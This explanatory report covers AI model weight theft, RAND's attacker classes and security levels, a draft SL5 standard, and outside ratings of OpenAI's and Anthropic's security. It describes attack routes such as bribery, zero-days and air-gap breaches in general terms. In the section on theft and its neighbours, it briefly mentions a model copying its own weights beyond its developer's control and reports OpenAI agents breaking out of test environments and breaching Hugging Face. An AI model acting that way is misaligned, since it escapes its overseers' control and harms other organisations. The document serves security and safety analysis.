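# Theft of AI model weights and the end of controlled use of research-capable AI

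## Model weights, controlled use and what counts as theft

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The weights start out close to random, and training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model predicts its training data a little better each time. When training stops, the weights contain what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes weights as the parameters through which a model turns an input into an output.

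Weight theft, also called exfiltration, is the unauthorized copying of that file out of its developer's control. Companies have always had commercial reasons to worry about it. It also became a concern for AI safety because one plan for making advanced AI safe relies on a developer using a very capable model for safety research under rules the developer sets. This plan is based on the assumption that nobody else is running the same model under different rules or no rules.

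### An expensive process and a small file

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and making one takes skilled staff, huge amounts of data and a great deal of computing. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years of computing and reportedly cost $78 million, while Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Both models are old now, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls the weights the end product of this whole investment. Anyone who wants to reproduce them without stealing them has to make that investment again, including working out the developer's methods.

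Someone who copies the file needs far less. Besides the weights, RAND lists computing power for inference, which means running a finished model, and knowledge of the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections into which the numbers fit. RAND estimated the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The architecture is a weak barrier because it contains much less information than the weights, many more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. An attacker might even infer it from the structure of the stolen file.

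If a hypothetical company, Developer A, has a model with 2 trillion weights stored at one byte each, the file is 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. This size is realistic. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published the full weights of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Running a model requires loading its weights into the memory of AI chips. Ten chips with 200 gigabytes each can hold Developer A's whole model, though a working system needs somewhat more memory for the requests in progress. A serious research effort would run thousands of copies at once, which takes a data center.

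Customers expect Developer A's model to be online at all hours, and RAND points out that this limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold the weights. But hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read the weights file, which makes it easier to defend. The company can give users an interface that passes questions and answers but no weights.

### What the developer controls, and what a copy ends

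Controlled use is use under the developer's access rules, safeguards and monitoring for misuse. While Developer A has the only copies of the weights, all use of the model is controlled, because it passes through machines that Developer A governs. Bengio and colleagues describe several levels of access in which the company keeps the weights. It can reserve the model for itself, offer it inside an app, take requests from customers' own programs, or let customers adapt it to their needs. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as refusing harmful requests, and others are filters on the model's inputs and outputs. If testers find a dangerous flaw, Developer A can fix it for everybody at once, close accounts, or take the model offline.

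These powers matter more when the model is research-capable, meaning it can do a substantial share of AI research and development. Developer A then also decides which problems the model works on, how many copies run, which systems they can access, and whether to use their results to train a stronger successor.

None of this applies to a copy running on someone else's chips. The closest real comparison is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible. Hosting sites can delete the file, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy keeps it. Users can also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues think stolen weights would pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations. The thief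 would also face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that now push companies toward caution.

Some of the losses are less obvious. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A thief would have a copy of the model itself, so attacks that work on the copy should work on the version Developer A is still selling. Developer A might also struggle to prove that the copy came from its model. Companies can put identifying patterns into weights, but making those patterns survive later modification is an unsolved problem.

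The theft leaves the original in place, however. Developer A's researchers could keep using the same model with the same safeguards and monitoring. They would have lost exclusive access, and whether that matters depends on what they wanted the model for.

### The window, and the claim about it

Alignment research aims to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, and to keep doing so as the systems grow more capable. AI that can do a useful part of this work may well arrive before AI that could cause a catastrophe, and the window is the period between the two. Developer A wants 24 months of controlled use within the window to turn the model's output into safety methods good enough for whatever it builds next.

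The claim is that theft could close the window however well that work is going. By definition, a model inside the window is not catastrophic in itself, so a thief could close the window only by using the model to build something more dangerous. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short brief for people who want to work on the problem, describes how a well-resourced state or company could steal a model capable of improving itself, give it computing power without appropriate safety measures, and lose control of the resulting superintelligence. Developer A's alignment findings would help prevent this only if the thief had them and chose to apply them. A few months into the 24-month period, most of those findings would not exist yet.

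Theft could also lead the developer itself to cut short the period of controlled use. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a rival with the stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage and worsen the race between countries. A developer that has just lost its lead may decide that it no longer has time for the remaining months of caution, even if nothing catastrophic happens on the thief's machines.

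The risk in question is the chance that someone steals the weights in time, multiplied by the chance that such a theft ends useful controlled use. With made-up values of 40 and 50 percent, the risk is 20 percent. It helps to keep the two chances separate because people can agree on the risk but want Developer A to spend its money on quite different things. Someone who thinks theft is nearly certain but unlikely to end useful controlled use can reach the same figure as someone who thinks theft is unlikely but would almost certainly end it.

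A theft in month 3 of the 24 puts 21 months of controlled use at risk, while a theft in month 23 puts only one at risk. But if Developer A has been improving the model, the later thief gets a better one and starts closer to dangerous capabilities. The effect of a theft also depends on what the thief could have obtained without stealing. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If that gap persisted, anyone could download a rough equal of Developer A's original model by about month 12. Stealing the original model would then give the thief a head start of some months. Even with perfect security, Developer A would lose exclusive control of that level of capability within the 24 months.

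### Theft and its neighbors

Weight theft, in the sense that matters for Developer A, means a person taking the weight file. The thief may be an intruder or an insider, who has legitimate access and steals either on their own initiative or because someone has bribed, coerced or planted them. Headline writers also use "theft" for several other things.

An open release such as Moonshot's is not theft, since the developer gives up control on purpose, though each release changes what a stolen model is worth. Accidental leaks are harder to classify. RAND knows of one leading model, perhaps two, that leaked and could not be recalled. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta, the owner of Facebook, in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A leak counts as much as a theft in assessing harm, because a copy on the open internet is as hard to recall as one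 inside an intelligence agency, and more people have it. It counts for less in assessing how likely theft is, because it shows that a company can mishandle the file, which is weak evidence about whether a determined state could take one that its owner is trying hard to guard.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. The copier asks the model many questions through its ordinary interface and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026 American law enforcement and intelligence officials accused Chinese companies of copying American technology this way, as Rozen and Vicens (2026) reported in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*. The warning concerned six firms and covered Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model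 Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation does not count as weight theft, because the copier gets only an imitation and Developer A can cut off the supply of answers by closing accounts. It can still shrink the lead that makes Developer A's weights worth stealing.

Stealing access to a model does not count as weight theft either. In a practice known as LLMjacking, criminals steal a business's credentials for a language model and resell the access. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. The victim can stop the losses by revoking the credentials, but a developer has no equivalent way to stop the use of copied weights.

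Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building models, are small enough to leak in a conversation. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. In August 2026, a federal judge threw out part of former Google software engineer Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing AI trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Stealing algorithmic secrets is not weight theft, because the secrets do not let anyone run Developer A's model, and whoever obtains them still has to pay for a training run. But they would make a theft of weights more useful by helping the thief build the next model.

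Finally, a model might copy its own weights to machines beyond the developer's control without any person wanting it to. The result would be the same as in a theft, but the cause would be a failure of alignment, and the likelihood would depend more on the model's behavior than on any spy agency's budget. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists this danger separately from theft by people, and an estimate of human theft should leave it out. Self-copying also differs from a model acting where it should not. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments in 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, after OpenAI had missed several warning signs. That incident caused alarm because the models got into another company's systems, which can happen without the weights leaving the developer's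 machines.

### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. By early December 2026, still no confirmed theft of a frontier model had come to light.

The closest thing to a change came that October, when Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, disclosed two breaches. In the first, a financially motivated criminal group used internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, intruders reached development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own program on them. The company said the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks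 AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) specifically mentions unfinished model weights. Criminals therefore seem to have reached some model weights, but these belonged to a few customers, and neither report mentions a frontier model.

The lack of public reports is decent evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model to publish or openly sell it, but poor evidence about theft by intelligence services. A state that stole a model for its own use would have every reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice the theft or might not tell anyone. The lack of reports also doesn't show whether defenses have held or whether nobody capable has yet made a full attempt. Developer A protects its weights at security level 3, the middle of RAND's five levels, which should stop criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government.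 Among real developers, security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below this level, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a *Financial Times* story.

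## Grading weight security: attackers, attack routes and the five levels

RAND defines its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. It sorted attackers into five classes, listed the routes they could take to a company's weights, asked experts which classes could manage each route, and then chose defenses to match each class.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, describe operations rather than organizations. The same spy agency could mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly its government wants the result. RAND's figures below are rough upper limits.

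| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
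| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state powers such as intercepting communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 covers both a gang of ten professional hackers and a single disgruntled researcher, who has less skill and money but can already get at sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes about the same investment, though the measures only partly overlap. A company has to defend against both to reach SL3.

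The budgets understate the resources a state can use in an attack. An OC4 budget of $10 million is $100,000 for each of 100 people working for a year, which would cover their wages and not much else. Anything else the attack needs comes from investments the state has already made, so RAND warns against pricing an attack at what an outsider would pay for the tools. For example, a state that found a flaw in a popular browser for one operation can reuse it in the next at little extra cost.

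The top cyber-capable countries can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most. A developer that could stop OC4 but not OC5 operations would be protected against most of the state attacks it might face, though perhaps not the most dangerous one. RAND mostly assumes that the state is foreign and working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government was willing to use its domestic powers to get them.

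### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes an attacker could use to get closer to the weights. It included a route if it found evidence of real-world use, if several experts vouched for cases that have stayed secret, or, for a new kind of attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to work.

Four of the nine categories cover ordinary hacking. Attackers can run their own code on the company's machines by exploiting software flaws, including ones the defender doesn't yet know about (zero-days). They can steal or guess credentials, break the system that checks credentials, or bypass that system, for example by finding a forgotten, less protected copy of the weights. A fifth category, specific to AI, includes flaws in machine-learning software, tampered components, and prompts that cause a system to run code. RAND also puts distillation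 here, because its scope includes mimicking a model.

The other four categories go beyond normal computer security. Attackers can get at data or networks that seem out of reach, for example by tapping cables or picking up the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. They can enter the premises, whether to plant a small device or as part of an armed break-in or military takeover. They can compromise equipment, code or a vendor in the company's supply chain. Or they can bribe or extort people, or get an agent hired.

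Some of these attacks are cheap. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Each category of attack is also a separate path to the weights, so a company can't make up for poorly guarded buildings by patching its software faster.

### How RAND scored the routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security and two specialists in insider threats. They first estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, then commented on RAND's draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than true averages. If attackers of a given class had already carried out an attack,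 RAND set aside any opinion that it was infeasible for that class.

Each score covers a fifth of the probability scale. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent that one operation succeeds against one target, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. Five of the 38 rows look like this:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
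| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing someone to cooperate | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching an air-gapped network digitally | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An amateur has close to an even chance of tricking staff. The score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3, so by these estimates a criminal syndicate has a better than 60 percent chance of buying useful help. Getting an agent hired is beyond most syndicates, but a standard state operation has a roughly even chance of doing it, and a top-priority one is very likely to succeed. The last row should worry anyone who plans to rely on an air-gapped network (one with no connection to the outside world), because the experts gave a top-priority operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting into one.

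Each score is the chance that a single operation brings the attacker closer to the weights, not the chance of stealing them. A theft usually takes several such steps, and three independent steps that each work 70 percent of the time will all work only 34 percent of the time. The scores also assume that the victim is an average tech company with SL1 defenses, plus whatever particular defense the attack has to overcome. But repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances. A route that works 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of working at least once in five independent tries.

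The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed widely about break-ins, supply-chain attacks and spies, and about what OC4 and OC5 operations can do, so the scores are least reliable where a company worried about state attackers most needs them. RAND suspects the scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone reasoning from public cases will miss most of them.

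The scores also date from 2024. RAND gave distillation a 2 for both OC3 and OC4 and marked the score as an estimate that could change very quickly. The American accusations of September 2026 suggest the score is now too low.

RAND turned the scores into levels by putting each defense in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so programs against insider threats start at SL3. Using leverage over an organization scores 1 for everyone below OC4, so the vetting of investors starts at SL4. Nine rows in the table have this pattern of 1s up to OC3 and higher scores for states, though RAND counts eight in its text. RAND then adjusted the lists of defenses over several rounds of expert comment.

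### What each level requires

SL1 should stop amateurs. A company can do much of what SL1 requires by using modern cloud services and turning on their security features, such as multifactor authentication, access logs and regular updates.

SL2 should stop most professional attackers who are not making a special effort. It mainly means doing standard security well everywhere, because opportunists look for whatever the company forgot to secure. The company keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, tracks every copy, and has outsiders review its defenses. RAND leaves insiders out of this level, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a company that has reached it.

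SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The company must assume that an attacker may already be inside, or may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. It stores the weights centrally, cuts the number of people with access, and requires those who keep access to use a software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team, with access to designs and code, tries to break in. The company also monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and maintains two independent layers of security.

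SL4 should stop most standard state operations. The company increases its independent layers of security to four, isolates the machines that store the weights, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them. It also adopts confidential computing, which protects the weights inside the chip while the model is running. RAND considered this technology not yet ready for production in mid-2024. The security team looks for zero-days itself and can refuse when other departments want to compromise on security.

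RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that someone could "plausibly" claim would thwart most top-priority operations. The weights sit on a completely isolated network except in production use, and strict rules prevent even approved staff from taking much data out of the room. Everyone who enters is supervised. The company develops its own hardware and software or gets them from an extremely reliable source, and it has eight independent layers of security. If a critical system breaks down, staff may not plug in an outside device to diagnose it. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

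SL4 requires a different kind of defense from SL3, as well as more of it. An OC4 attacker may have a large stock of zero-days, so the company can't trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at any point where one failure would expose the weights. A limit built into a dedicated circuit can hold even after an attacker has taken over the computers around it. The company may have to change how it sets up its data centers to install such hardware.

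States are also good at recruiting people. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that a rival power has compromised about 0.5 percent of the employees who know a leading American company's secrets. If each person carries that risk independently, a group of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one compromised member, compared with about 10 percent for a group of 20. Cutting access is less disruptive if staff can still use the weights through a narrow interface.

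RAND expected that reaching SL5 would also require help from the national security community. The security professionals Dean polled at workshops largely agreed, and they leaned toward thinking that reaching SL5 would take more than six months even if the government treated it as a top priority.

### A first standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first detailed standard for SL5. It appeared in May 2026 as a preliminary draft dated March. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that worked on it with security staff from AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The task force wants these companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

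The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that many high-security organizations already use. Many of the controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in. One, for example, requires two people to authorize certain actions but doesn't specify which. Thiergart and colleagues fill in some of the blanks and add guidance for AI companies, so that a company already following the catalog can see what SL5 would add. For now the draft covers only requirements with long lead times, chiefly buildings, chips and vetted staff, because a company that waits until it needs these things will get them years too late.

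Under the draft, all work on protected models takes place on a network with no outside connection. The weights are kept on that network in "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Experiments that the AI designs and carries out run elsewhere on the network in confined environments, so the model can do research without its weights leaving the enclave.

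Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, so copying the weights out would take unacceptably long even if nobody noticed. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues admit may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

At least two authorized people must be present at all times in the rooms that hold this equipment. The racks that process the weights go inside enclosures that weaken escaping electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because a state could otherwise extract information from those signals.

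The chips may be the slowest part. A chip has to decrypt weights to compute with them, so Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips that can block access from the rest of the computer and resist physical tampering. They note that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a separate processor, and that commercial security models don't cover physical attacks. Buyers have to ask for these protections while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

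Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. A company can ask staff to fill in a disclosure form modeled on the government's, but it can check the answers only against sources that private firms can lawfully use. Governments and their contractors can also get stronger network encryption equipment than other companies can. Until a complete version of the standard exists, a company's claim to have reached SL5 rests on its own judgment.

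### Extending the scale to algorithmic secrets

A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these secrets, with five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the same five classes of attacker. It keeps the nine categories of attack route but lists 44 routes, six of them new. Most of the new routes exist because people can see, remember or repeat a secret. For instance, a former employee may take an idea to a rival, or a stranger may draw it out in conversation. The 20 experts who took part in the study judged several routes, such as exploiting exposed credentials, feasible even for amateurs.

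Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. The main defense is compartmentalization, or letting each person know only what their job requires. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. ISL3 adds formal compartments with access lists, ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones. ISL5 also bans remote work on the secrets, restricts travel and may involve living on site. These restrictions make AI research harder because people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

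A developer therefore needs separate grades for its weights and its secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on secrets if it considers the weights the more likely target. But a stolen method can be worth more than any single model, because it can improve every model the thief later trains.

Weak security for secrets can also make strong security for weights less useful, because a rival can use stolen methods to train an equivalent model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace held, a rival that stole every improvement for 24 months could then match Developer A's current model with an eighth of the computing it would need today.

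### Can any level keep out a state?

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether the most capable attackers can be stopped. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

The pessimists' argument has merit. A model has to run to be useful, so a chip has to hold its weights unencrypted, technicians have to service the machines, and its answers have to go to users outside the building. OC5 attackers also have techniques years ahead of public knowledge, and a company can't test its defenses against a technique it doesn't know about.

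RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities for running models, with strictly separated systems, physically one-way data links and communication protocols mathematically proven correct. According to RAND, companies could build them today with proven technologies. But they have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Developer A could probably use a finished model in such a facility, but it would have more trouble doing alignment research there, because that often involves retraining the model or studying its weights with new code.

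Developer A needs to keep the file safe for only 24 months, so a defense that stretched a two-month theft into a three-year one would be good enough. A hardware cap on outgoing data might do this even if an attacker got past every other defense by some unknown method. RAND reports a heated debate about such caps, which some experts considered incredibly useful and others considered ineffective and very disruptive. The caps don't stop someone from carrying the drives out of the building, so the company would still need guards and vetting.

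Defenses therefore make a difference even against a state, though the pessimists are probably right that nobody can guarantee they will stop a top-priority operation.

### Compliance and security

Companies may also work toward the grade instead of toward security. A company could meet almost every requirement of SL3 and still lose its weights through one forgotten copy. RAND admits that an overly prescriptive list can distract a company from its particular needs. In recent years, general cybersecurity frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and now tend to let each organization set its own requirements.

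RAND argues that without a common scale, companies can have very different ideas of good security. That may be acceptable when a company is risking only its own money, but much of the harm from a stolen frontier model would fall on other people. RAND presents its lists as a starting point and says explicitly that they are not a compliance regime.

If governments wanted such a regime, a list of requirements would be only part of it. In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, RAND counts requirements as one of four essential elements, along with capable leadership and institutions, verification, and enforcement. The levels also partly guard against box-ticking by including tests. From SL3, an outside expert team attacks the company's systems, and from SL4, testers repeatedly try to take the weights. The results of these tests are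 better evidence of a developer's security than the number of measures it has adopted.

### Putting a probability on a level

RAND defines SL3 as the level at which a system can "likely" thwart OC3 attackers. It does not specify how likely, against how many attempts, or for how long, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether it had reached SL3.

In Dean's AI 2027 version of the scale, a company reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal its frontier weights in under two months. On a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, the company must have a 95 percent chance of keeping the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of the past month's insights.

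Suppose Developer A only just meets the definition for level 3 and faces a new OC3 attempt every two months. That makes 12 attempts in 24 months, and the chance of defeating them all is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54 percent. If three groups tried in each two-month period, the chance would be 16 percent. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which probably makes them too low, because a defense that has beaten one group is more likely to beat the next, and the company can fix any weakness that a failed attempt reveals. Even so, a company could meet the definition and still have close to even odds of losing its weights during the period that matters.

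The definition is also hard to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that attackers succeed less than 5 percent of the time, a company would have to stop 59 independent attempts in a row. Nobody is going to stage 59 realistic OC5 operations at up to $1 billion each, so in practice the 95 percent will come from expert judgment, as RAND's scores did. Giving a number still helps, because experts can be held accountable for it and other people can use it in a calculation.

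The two-month limit is also hard to square with the upper attacker classes, because an OC4 operation takes about a year and an OC5 operation takes several. The definition makes sense if the two months cover only getting the data out, and Dean ties the levels to the rate at which an attacker would have to copy the file. If they cover the whole operation, a company could pass the test and still be vulnerable to any state willing to spend a year preparing.

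### Grading Developer A

Suppose reviewers find that Developer A has central storage, a narrow interface to the weights, joint approval for sensitive operations, a working insider-threat program and two independent layers of security. An outside team that knows the system well has also tried and failed to get the weights. If the reviewers find no serious gap in any of the nine categories, Developer A is at SL3. A single unguarded copy of the weights on a research server would keep it from reaching SL3, however good its other security was.

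Developer A can't claim SL4 because it hasn't isolated the storage or put a hardware limit on outgoing data, and better staff training would not change that. Its algorithmic secrets need a separate grade, probably a lower one, since hundreds of people may need to know them. A standard state operation against Developer A might fail, but an SL3 grade doesn't justify relying on that.

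## Where the leading developers stand on that scale

The public grades for real developers come from people who saw much less than Developer A's reviewers, who could inspect everything. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If the assessments are right, both companies protect their weights about as well as Developer A does, or slightly worse, and neither can count on stopping a standard state operation.

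### The ratings of December 2026

*Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) reports that the newspaper got the ratings from two people who knew the results. Faisal reported that Anthropic disputed the story, named RAND as the grader, and said RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

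Within two days, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) had reported the ratings in Israel and Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) had reported them in India. Both reports trace back to the same two people, so their agreement does not further confirm the ratings.

RAND wrote the scale and presumably knows how to apply it, but a grade given from outside can be too low or too high. An assessor who can't see a company's internal controls may grade it too low, which is presumably Anthropic's complaint. The same assessor would miss a forgotten copy of the weights, which alone would rule out SL3. Anthropic's objection is therefore a good reason to treat the grade as uncertain, but it gives little reason to think the true grade is higher.

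Brianna Rosen used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their systems. According to Faisal, she told the newspaper on the record that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against a state as capable as China. Her judgment is independent evidence only to the extent that her study of the companies was independent of RAND's.

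Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. She thinks they could do much more and should be required to.

Rosen's account suggests why they haven't. According to Mehta, she said that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access, and these measures could slow the development of new models. A company that adopts them alone bears the whole slowdown, while much of the benefit goes to others. Rosen also wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. They would then know what the best state attackers can do, which a private company can't find out by spending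 more money.

### What Anthropic says about its own defenses

Anthropic's own publications support the main point of the ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security practitioner's reading of the company's risk report for February to July, describes an appendix on weight security. Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel chains of zero-days. It also states that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers.

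The company's previous report, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), drew the boundary in more detail. It excluded state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company, roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using zero-days, and sophisticated insiders. A footnote defines these insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access.

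That definition depends on access rather than skill. An ordinary engineer with standing access to the right machines counts as a "sophisticated" insider, and so does a colleague who is only allowed to request access. The standard therefore doesn't cover the people best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic could meet its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and still fall short of RAND's third level, SL3. The names are easy to confuse, but ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's own scale and covers safeguards against misuse as well as security. SL3 requires protection against insiders as well as syndicates, so a company that could stop every syndicate but not a researcher with access to the weights would be below SL3, though it might satisfy ASL-3.

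### Ten controls

Both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports list the same ten notable controls. Four of them make stolen credentials less useful:

- Staff log in with hardware keys that don't work on a fake login page.
- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject commands from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

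Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments and blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. A second employee must approve each request for access to the weights. Employee devices run only approved software, and the network separates systems by sensitivity. Anthropic also monitors centrally for unusual activity.

Joint approval is an SL3 measure, and a limit on outgoing data partly meets SL4. But RAND's SL4 calls for hardware to enforce the limit, while Anthropic describes network-level restrictions, and a state may be able to take over the equipment that enforces them.

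Anthropic presents the ten as a selection, so it may have others it hasn't published, but those it lists are almost entirely digital. The company sorts attacks into six categories: compromised employee devices, supply-chain attacks, physical attacks, compromised cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation (gaining more access than one should have) and data exfiltration. None of these matches RAND's category for bribing, extorting or planting people. This is consistent with Anthropic leaving sophisticated insiders out of scope, but RAND's experts thought bribery would probably work even for a criminal syndicate.

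The list did not change between February and August, though individual controls may have become stronger. The models they protect did become stronger. In February the company's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. By August it had Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only by invitation because of that model's hacking ability, and an unreleased model that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as stronger.

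Restricting access to a model limits who can use it through Anthropic but doesn't protect its weights from theft. According to ai.rud.is, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells publicly, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 and differs only in having broader filters to block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, because the filters run outside the weights and wouldn't be stolen with them.

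A model that a company uses only internally could be easier to protect, since the company doesn't have to serve it to customers around the clock from many data centers. Its actual security depends on where the company keeps it and how many researchers can access it.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. It also expects models to improve faster than defenses mature, which would let any motivated attacker mount more sophisticated attacks. Finally, it expects theft to become more attractive as other ways of copying a model are closed. These forecasts come from the company that has to pay for the defenses, and they could serve as an excuse for slow progress. The growth in providers, at least, results from Anthropic's own choices.

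### How the standard changed

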